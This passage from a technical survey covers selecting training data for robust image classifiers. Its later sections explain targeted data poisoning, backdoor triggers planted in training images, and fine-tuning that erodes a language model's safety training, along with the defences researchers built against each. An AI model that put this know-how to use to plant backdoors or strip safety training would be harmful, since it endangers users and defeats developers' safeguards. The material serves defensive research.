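The effect on individual test images was much larger. Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training images that each raised the chance of a correct answer on some test image by at least 15 points. In CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 such pairs. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended on just one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, had the following effect:

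| Test images | Accuracy, all training images | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The 888 images account for 2.4 of the 2.5 points lost. Some of this loss is specific to CIFAR-100, which contains many near-duplicates. The training images with the most influence were almost always near-copies of the test image or from the same set of photographs, and new photographs would rarely have such a close match in the training set. However, more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and in most of those cases the training and test images only looked alike.

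Feldman and Zhang picked these training images for their effect on the test set, so selecting images by a difficulty score would not give exactly the same ones. EasyCore probably still removes many of them, because Ramesh and colleagues intend AIGN to measure how likely a network is to memorise an image.

### Difficult classes

Ramesh and colleagues found from the AIGN scores that some ImageNet classes are harder to learn than others, so on ImageNet they kept the same number of images from every class. A single cut-off for the whole dataset would have taken far more images from the hard classes.

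Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, measured this imbalance on ImageNet for many difficulty scores. Selecting images by any of these scores made class sizes less equal, whether they removed easy or hard images. Some classes consisted almost entirely of low-scoring images and others of high-scoring ones. To limit the imbalance, they kept at least half of an equal share of images from each class. If a developer keeps 40% of ImageNet, an equal share is about 512 images per class, so the minimum is 256.

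Keeping an equal number of images from each class doesn't protect the rare subtypes within a class, because EasyCore still keeps only the easiest images of each class. An equal share may also be too small for a hard class. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) argue in *DRoP* (distributionally robust pruning) that hard classes should get more images than easy ones. Here "robust" means accurate on every class rather than resistant to attack.

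They illustrate the argument with two equally common classes and one feature. The easy class is centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the hard class on 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class. Training on twice as many hard-class examples moves the threshold towards the easy class, and both error rates become 9.1%. The average error rises only from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

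This works if the developer removes examples at random within each class. Removing those nearest each class's centre also removes more examples from the easy class, but it leaves the balance near the threshold unchanged, so the threshold hardly moves.

For image classifiers, DRoP first trains a network on the full data and measures its accuracy $r_k$ on held-out images of each class. It then keeps this share of class $k$, chosen at random:

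$$d_k = \frac{d\,(1-r_k)}{Z}$$

Here $d$ is the share of the whole dataset to keep, and $Z$ is the average of the classes' error rates, weighted by class size. If two classes are the same size, with accuracies of 90% and 70%, and half the data is to be kept, DRoP keeps 25% of the easier class and 75% of the harder one. If a class's share comes out above 100%, DRoP keeps the whole class and divides the excess among the other classes.

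Pruning CIFAR-100 to half its size with DRoP raised a VGG-19's accuracy on its worst class from 35.8% to 45.4%, but lowered its average accuracy by just under 6 points. A method that kept all the data and gave hard classes more weight in the loss raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points.

Vysogorets and colleagues also found that good average accuracy can hide the loss of whole classes. Dynamic Uncertainty keeps the images whose predicted probability for the true class varies most during training. It had arguably the best average accuracy of the existing methods for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, but when it kept 10% of the data, some classes had no images left. It removed the most images from the classes that were hardest for a network trained on the full dataset. EL2N and GraNd, which keep hard images, produced smaller gaps between classes.

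### Groups and unfamiliar images

Keeping only easy images can also teach a network to rely on the background. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The exceptions, such as a waterbird in a forest, are hard for a network that has learned to use the background. Removing them lets the network classify an even larger share of the training images correctly from the background alone.

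*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) reports results for very small coresets, at most 10% of the data, ranked by EL2N:

| Images kept | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 95.1% | 29.1% |
| Random | 95.3% | 40.5% |
| Hardest | 96.7% | 68.5% |
| Random, equal numbers per group | 95.6% | 88.6% |

Training on the easiest images rather than random ones barely changes average accuracy, but accuracy on the worst group differs by 11 points. Balancing the groups helped far more than choosing images by difficulty, although it requires group labels. The advantage of hard images is less reliable in small coresets, where both average and worst-group accuracy can drop sharply.

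Sorscher and colleagues tested networks on 17 sets of distorted or restyled images. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet averaged 58.2% accuracy on these sets. Removing the easiest half of the training images lowered this to 56.0%, and removing the hardest half lowered it to 49.8%. The network trained without the hardest half was also less accurate on ordinary images, so its lower score on the distorted and restyled ones is part of a general loss of accuracy.

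### Robust accuracy by class

None of these results measure resistance to attack. Vysogorets and colleagues cite five earlier papers which found that adversarial training widens the accuracy gap between classes even when the dataset is balanced. Removing hard images from adversarial training may widen that gap further.

The evidence is indirect. Ramesh and colleagues report only averages over classes. Most of Lee and colleagues' gain from removal disappeared when they balanced the classes, so the gain may have come with lower accuracy on the harder classes. Reporting the worst class's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the average would take no extra computation.

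### How the amount of data changes the choice

Sorscher and colleagues found that the better examples to keep depend on how much data the developer starts with. They analysed a linear classifier, the student, that learns from $P$ examples with $N$ normally distributed features. Another linear classifier, the teacher, supplies the labels:

$$y = \mathrm{sign}(T \cdot x)$$

A briefly trained probe with weights $J$ gives each example the margin $J \cdot (y\,x)$, which is large for easy examples. The developer then trains a new student on only a share of the examples. Test error is lower if the developer keeps the easiest examples when $P/N$ is small and the hardest when it is large.

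A cruder student shows why easy examples win when data are scarce. Suppose it sets its weights to the average of the kept examples, after reversing the sign of those in the negative class. If the kept examples lie at an average distance $\bar m$ from the teacher's boundary and there are $P'$ of them, the angle $\phi$ between the student's weights and the teacher's satisfies

$$\cos\phi \approx \frac{\bar m}{\sqrt{\bar m^2 + N/P'}}$$

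The average distance is about 1.75 for the easiest fifth of the data and 0.13 for the hardest fifth. With one kept example for every ten features, the student is wrong 34% of the time after training on the easy examples and 49% after training on the hard ones, which is hardly better than guessing.

With plenty of data, a student that fits the examples exactly can learn much more from hard examples than from easy ones. About $N$ points on the boundary are enough to fix its position, while many different boundaries fit a set of points far from it.

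A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 showed the same switch when Sorscher and colleagues ranked the images by EL2N. On ImageNet, where data are plentiful, keeping hard images helped only a little. Keeping the 80% of images with the highest memorisation scores gave a top-5 accuracy of 90.7%, compared with 89.9% for a random 80% and 90.8% for all the images. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five classes the network scores highest. Retraining the same network could change the result by about half a point in either direction.

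The ranking also has to be accurate. If the probe's boundary is tilted 10° from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a large dataset brings no further benefit. At 20°, the limit is 46%. Vulnerability scores also come from an imperfect model, so a similar limit probably applies to them, although the theory assumes no attacker and no labeling errors.

Later work supports the switch. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves that keeping easy examples is optimal when there are few examples per feature, and that a slightly modified version of keeping hard examples is optimal when there are many. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) extends the theory to filters that also check whether labels are correct, which is closer to real datasets, where wrong labels are more common among hard images.

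Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, found that hard examples can make a poor small training set. A network trained on the hardest 5% of CIFAR-10, ranked by EL2N after one epoch, had a clean accuracy of 15.0%, while the worst of 30 random subsets of that size gave 55.5%. Ranking the images after 20 epochs raised the accuracy to 32.1%, still about 30 points below random selection. When they kept half the data or more, a score that favours hard images often performed best.

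The training set size at which outliers become the better choice depends on the task. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, it was about 10,000 images on Fashion-MNIST and about 20,000 on CIFAR-10, while on MNIST outliers were better at every size. EasyCore's clean accuracy on ImageNet shows a similar change with size. It is higher than random selection's with 5% of the images but 3.2 points lower with 20%.

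### The cost of scoring

A random subset takes almost no time to choose. In September 2026, Liu and Han published a comparison of 11 selection methods that counts the time spent choosing images as well as the time spent training. Two of the methods choose at random, and the others have to process the whole dataset first.

Liu and Han set eight time budgets on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny-ImageNet, and let each method use its best combination of subset size and number of epochs. A simple strategy won all 16 times, whether it was a class-balanced random subset, a new random subset in each epoch, or all the images for fewer epochs. The winning strategies beat the best scoring method that fit the budget by between 0.2 and 7.1 points. The closest results are uncertain, because when Liu and Han varied their time estimates at random by up to 10%, a scoring method won at least one CIFAR-10 budget in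 17% of trials.

On ImageNet, they compared methods at a total of about 17 hours each:

| Training images | Epochs | Hours choosing | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44 | 0 | 66.17% |
| Random 70%, class-balanced | 63 | 0 | 65.83% |
| Herding, 50% | 59 | 5.5 | 64.12% |
| Forgetting, 50% | 64 | 4.6 | 63.24% |
| EL2N, 50% | 40 | 9.1 | 61.30% |

Herding picks images whose average features match those of the whole class, and Forgetting favours images that the network learns and then gets wrong again. The last two results come from single runs.

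Choosing a smaller subset hardly reduces scoring time, because the method still has to score every image. When the subset was 5% of ImageNet, scoring took 62% to 77% of the total time. Some methods did choose better images than random selection, but training on more random images would have been a better use of the time. With a tenth of Tiny-ImageNet, Herding beat a random subset by 3.9 points. A random 14% would have matched it, and the time Herding spent on scoring would have been enough to train on a random 30%. Across 54 comparisons at equal subset size, the scoring methods had lower accuracy than random selection in 34 and beat it by more than a point in only 9.

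Reusing a subset for several networks reduces the scoring computation per network. Random subsets can be reused too and need no scoring, so a scoring method is worthwhile only if its images give higher accuracy than randomly chosen ones.

Liu and Han measured clean accuracy after standard training, and none of their methods simply keeps the easiest images. Scoring time matters less for adversarial training, because each epoch takes much longer. The 40-epoch scoring run that Liu and Han used for several methods would take about as long as four epochs of adversarial training with 10 attack steps. EasyCore's scoring run is much longer, but a shorter one might work as well. Cutting Herding's scoring run from 40 epochs to 10 did not noticeably lower its accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet. A fair test of EasyCore would compare its robust accuracy with that of random selection and full-data training given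 the same total time, including scoring.

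## Vulnerability scores, poisoned data and harmful fine-tuning

An attacker who can't alter a model's inputs may still be able to tamper with its training data. The input then stays where it is and the decision boundary moves, so a score built for altered inputs may not apply. Researchers have built other scores for such attacks, and each measures something different:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the defender scores | What the score measures |
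|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | The input | Training images | How small a change to the image alters its predicted class |
| Targeted poisoning | Some training images | Test images | How easily tampered training data could change this image's predicted class |
| Backdoor | Some training images, often with their labels | Training images | How uncertain the model stays about the image during training |
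| Harmful fine-tuning | The data for a later round of training | Safety-training examples | How often the model's reply turns harmful during that later round |

"Vulnerable" therefore means something different for each attack, and an example that is safe from one may be exposed to another. Defenders against backdoors use their score to avoid images that an attacker may have planted, not to measure vulnerability.

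One part of the boundary-distance idea does carry over, which is the smallest change that alters a prediction. The change is now to the model's parameters instead of the input. For a linear classifier with the raw score $w \cdot x + b$, the two distances are

$$r_{\text{input}} = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_2} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{parameters}} = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\sqrt{\|x\|_2^2 + 1}}$$

A small raw score tends to make both distances short. But the first denominator is the same for every point and the second is not, so the rankings can differ. With $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$:

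| Point | Raw score | Distance in input | Distance in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 4 | 0.8 | 1.26 |
| (0, 2) | 3 | 0.6 | 1.34 |

The point (0, 2) is easier to attack by changing the input, and (3, 0) by changing the parameters. An attacker who poisons data can't set the parameters directly, so even the parameter distance is only a rough guide.

None of the scores for tampered training data rules out an attack, so they do not provide the guarantee that a robustness radius does.

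### Predicting which test images an attacker could corrupt

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the trained model to put one particular test image in a chosen wrong class. In *Not All Samples Are Equal*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that add faint noise to about 1% of the training images without changing their labels. The model's overall accuracy hardly changes, so the developer may not notice the attack.

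Xu and colleagues start from the linear case, where a small change to the model can flip its prediction for a test image near the decision boundary. They argue that distance to the boundary is not enough for neural networks because it ignores how the network learned. They propose three measures that a defender can compute from clean models, without running an attack.

Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of epochs in which the model classifies the test image correctly, averaged over $M$ training runs of $N$ epochs:

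$$\mathrm{EPA}(x) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{k}_{m,n}(x) = y\big]$$

This is close to the inverse of the error count that Lee and colleagues used for training images, but applied to images the model never trains on. Xu and colleagues used 100 runs of 40 epochs on CIFAR-10. That is a lot of training, but it scores every test image at once.

The poisoning distance $\delta$ is the smallest single step that makes a clean model with parameters $\theta$ predict the attacker's class $y_p$:

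$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : \hat{k}(x;\, \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y_p)) = y_p\}$$

Strictly, $\delta$ is a step size, not a distance. The length of the parameter change is $\delta$ times the length of the gradient, so two images with the same $\delta$ may need parameter changes of different sizes.

The third measure, $\tau$, estimates the poison budget, which is the share of the training set that the attacker must control. Let $\theta_p$ be the parameters after the step just described, and $g$ the average gradient of the loss on clean images at $\theta_p$. Training can settle at $\theta_p$ only if the poisoned images cancel the pull of the clean ones, which requires a share of at least

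$$\tau = \max\Big\{0,\; \frac{\theta_p \cdot g}{A}\Big\}$$

where $A$ depends only on the number of classes. This bound applies to those particular parameters. Other parameters might misclassify the same image and take less poison to reach, so $\tau$ is not a lower bound on the budget for attacking the image.

To test EPA, Xu and colleagues took the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring test images from each CIFAR-10 class and ran 72,000 attacks on them. They also ran several smaller tests. These are some of the success rates:

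| Test | High EPA | Low EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Planes, network trained from scratch | 47.3% | 93.8% |
| Pretrained network, feature collision attack | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Pretrained network, bullseye polytope attack | 49.8% | 94.7% |
| Planes, low-EPA images with final confidence above 0.98 | 46.8% | 90.5% |
| Dogs, 1% of training data poisoned | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| Dogs, 0.1% of training data poisoned | 26.3% | 66.2% |

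The first row probably overstates the difference, because clean models get some of the low-EPA images wrong. In 1,135 of the 9,000 pairings of a test image with a wrong class, at least one clean model ended up predicting that class. Xu and colleagues left these pairs out when they tested $\delta$ and $\tau$, but apparently not when they tested EPA. The pretrained-network rows avoid the problem because they cover only images that every clean run ended up classifying correctly.

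In the fourth row, the model's final confidence was slightly higher for the easily corrupted images (0.9999) than for the others (0.9985). The training history therefore contains information that the final output lacks. Choosing only confident images removed most of the variation in confidence, so this result doesn't show that confidence is useless in general.

Comparing the two extremes also overstates how useful a score is for typical images. On 200 randomly chosen plane images, the correlation between EPA and attack success was −0.51 for bullseye polytope but only −0.14 for gradient matching, the attack used in the first row. At −0.14, EPA accounts for about 2% of the variation in attack success.

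The 2025 results on Tiny-ImageNet did not hold up. Xu and colleagues had compared four images from each extreme of EPA. For one attack and target class, they found success rates of 18.8% for high EPA and 81.2% for low EPA, which they took as confirmation. In their revised version, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, the rates for the same attack and class were 65.6% for high EPA, 84.4% for middling EPA and 25.0% for low EPA. They now write that EPA doesn't consistently predict difficulty on this dataset, and suggest that 500 images per class are too few for a reliable training history.

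$\delta$ and $\tau$ depend on which wrong class the attacker targets, but EPA does not. For each true class, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong class that was hardest to reach with the one that was easiest. Both $\delta$ and $\tau$ were higher for the harder target in eight of the ten true classes. The differences were small compared with the variation between images.

They advise defenders to check low-EPA images first, by inspecting them or comparing several models' predictions. They also recommend judging poisoning attacks by their success on high-EPA images, because an average over random images makes an attack look stronger than it is against hard targets.

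EPA requires the true label, which a defender may not have. The revised version replaces it with the class the model predicted most often during training. When test images are ranked by how consistent their predictions are, this guess is right for 99.6% of the top fifth but only 46% of the bottom fifth, where the images most in need of protection are.

### Keeping uncertain images to exclude a backdoor

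A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model through its training data. The attacker adds a pattern to some training images, often relabelling them as a target class. A model trained on them then predicts the target class for any input with the pattern.

Since one simple pattern gives away the label, a network learns the poisoned images quickly and becomes confident about them. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, therefore train on the images about which the network stays uncertain. Their score averages the predictive entropy $H_t(x)$ over $T$ epochs, after rescaling it in each epoch to run from 0 to 1:

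$$\mathrm{CENT}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{H_t(x) - \min H_t}{\max H_t - \min H_t}$$

The method uses the first ten epochs of training to set the size of the coreset. The network then trains for 40 more epochs while the scores accumulate. In each of these epochs, it also retrains on the uncertain images with heavily softened labels, which raises their entropy and separates them further from the poisoned ones. Finally, a new network trains from scratch on the images with the highest scores.

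Zhao and Wressnegger tested eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, most of which poisoned 5% of the training images. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time. With the coreset, they succeeded 1.8% of the time on average and 5.7% in the worst case. Each of the five earlier defences in the main comparison failed against at least one attack.

Clean accuracy hardly changed. It averaged 94.38% with the coreset and 94.41% with no defence, even though the coreset held only 54% to 58% of the images. These results cover clean accuracy on datasets with and without poison:

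| Dataset | Clean accuracy, all images, no poison | Clean accuracy, coreset, no poison | Share kept under one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.64% | 94.77% | 54% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.36% | 98.12% | 33% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 62.22% | 61.19% | 82% |

This fits Sorscher and colleagues' finding that it is better to keep hard examples when data are plentiful. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has few images per class, the method lost a point of accuracy even though it kept most of the data.

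Zhao and Wressnegger also tried selecting images by DeepFool distance, along with two other established methods, and judged all three unsuitable. Their reasons, given for all three together, were that the methods chose unstable coresets, let in poisoned images so that the backdoor survived, or badly lowered clean accuracy.

Their other results suggest that DeepFool may do poorly because it measures one model at one point in training. Scores from a single epoch varied a lot between runs, and the gap between poisoned and clean images shrank late in training. Accumulating the scores over epochs fixed this for entropy and for the difference between the two highest probabilities, which is a rough stand-in for distance. A poisoned image can also be close to the boundary even when the model is confident, because removing a faint pattern may be enough to restore the image's original class.

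EasyCore keeps easy images, which could be dangerous if the data is poisoned. Suppose that 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poisoned and all of them rank among the easiest. Keeping the easiest 40% would then raise the share of poison from 5% to 12.5%. However, EasyCore's score measures input gradients rather than entropy, and whether it ranks poisoned images as easy is untested. Zhao and Wressnegger did not measure robust accuracy, and their coreset may instead favour the hard images that Lee and colleagues found harmful in adversarial training.

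Attackers who know the selection rule can weaken the defence by giving half of the poisoned images random labels, which is meant to make the network less certain about those images. With this change, one attack succeeded 30% of the time after selection. The random labels also lowered that attack's success rate on an undefended network, to 71%. Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

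### Safety training that a language model forgets

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests by showing them such requests paired with safe replies. A customer who later fine-tunes the model can undo this training, even with harmless data. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) found that the model forgets some of the safety examples more readily than others.

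They fine-tune a safety-trained model and check its reply to each safety example at $T$ points along the way. Let $h_i^t$ be 1 if the reply to example $i$ is harmful at point $t$, and 0 if it is safe. The vulnerability of the example is

$$\mathrm{ForgotNum}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[h_i^t > h_i^0\big]$$

An example is vulnerable if this count is above zero. If the model already gave a harmful reply to an example before fine-tuning, that example can never count as forgotten, so it is classed as invulnerable. Plain distance to the decision boundary has the same flaw when it ranks a confidently misclassified picture as safe.

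A developer doesn't know what data a customer will use, so Chen and colleagues instead estimate the groups with a general instruction dataset that has 10% harmful examples mixed in. This can work because the forgotten examples overlapped substantially across tasks and different shares of harmful data. The vulnerable examples were also more sensitive to changes in the model's parameters, and this finding is the closest link between their work and boundary distance.

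The method trains against such changes. For each group $i$, it minimizes

$$f_i(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,L_i(\theta) + \lambda\, L_i(\theta + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla L_i(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_i(\theta)\|}$$

This resembles adversarial training, except that it perturbs the parameters instead of the input. The perturbation $\epsilon_i$ is one step of length $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and $\lambda$ grows from 0 to 1 during training.

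At each step the program draws group $i$ with probability $q_i$ and trains the model on examples from it. It then multiplies $q_i$ by $\exp(\eta f_i / q_i)$ and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The program therefore draws a group with a high loss more often until the model learns that group about as well as the other.

Chen and colleagues safety-trained Llama 7B on 2,000 examples and then fine-tuned it on four tasks, with 10% harmful data in each. The tasks were SST-2 (judging the sentiment of film reviews), AG News (sorting news by topic), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and AlpacaEval (following general instructions). The harmful score is the percentage of replies to new malicious requests that a moderation model classified as harmful.

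| Task | Harmful score, ordinary safety training | Harmful score, best other defence | Harmful score, Vulnerability-Aware Alignment | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, Vulnerability-Aware Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 32.87 | 25.90 | 20.00 | 91.00% | 91.00% |
| AG News | 33.07 | 27.29 | 21.12 | 87.40% | 87.40% |
| GSM8K | 41.63 | 34.66 | 31.08 | 6.80% | 8.60% |
| AlpacaEval | 30.48 | 32.47 | 27.09 | 39.73% | 40.06% |
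| Average | 34.51 | 31.28 | 24.82 | 56.23% | 56.77% |

The harmful score fell on every task without a loss of task accuracy, although about a quarter of the replies were still harmful. The score fell least on AlpacaEval, by 3.4 points. When the fine-tuning data for SST-2 contained nothing harmful, the score fell from 23.11 to 12.35.

The groups also worked for a different model. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using the groups they had estimated with Llama. After five epochs of fine-tuning, its harmful score was 22.11, compared with 33.07 with ordinary safety training. This kind of vulnerability seems to be partly a property of the data, as Ramesh and colleagues argue for EasyCore's ranking of images.

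Further tests on SST-2 separate the effect of the groups from the rest of the method:

| Training | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 32.87 |
| Invulnerable examples only | 33.98 |
| Vulnerable examples only | 29.26 |
| Fixed probabilities that favour the smaller group | 28.64 |
| No groups | 26.42 |
| Full method, 10% of examples in the wrong group | 21.08 |
| Full method | 20.00 |

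About half of the improvement remained when the examples were not divided into groups, so that half presumably came from training against parameter changes. Grouping accounted for the other half, and the groups did not have to be exact. Training on either group alone lost most or all of the improvement, which is evidence against both discarding the vulnerable examples and training only on them.
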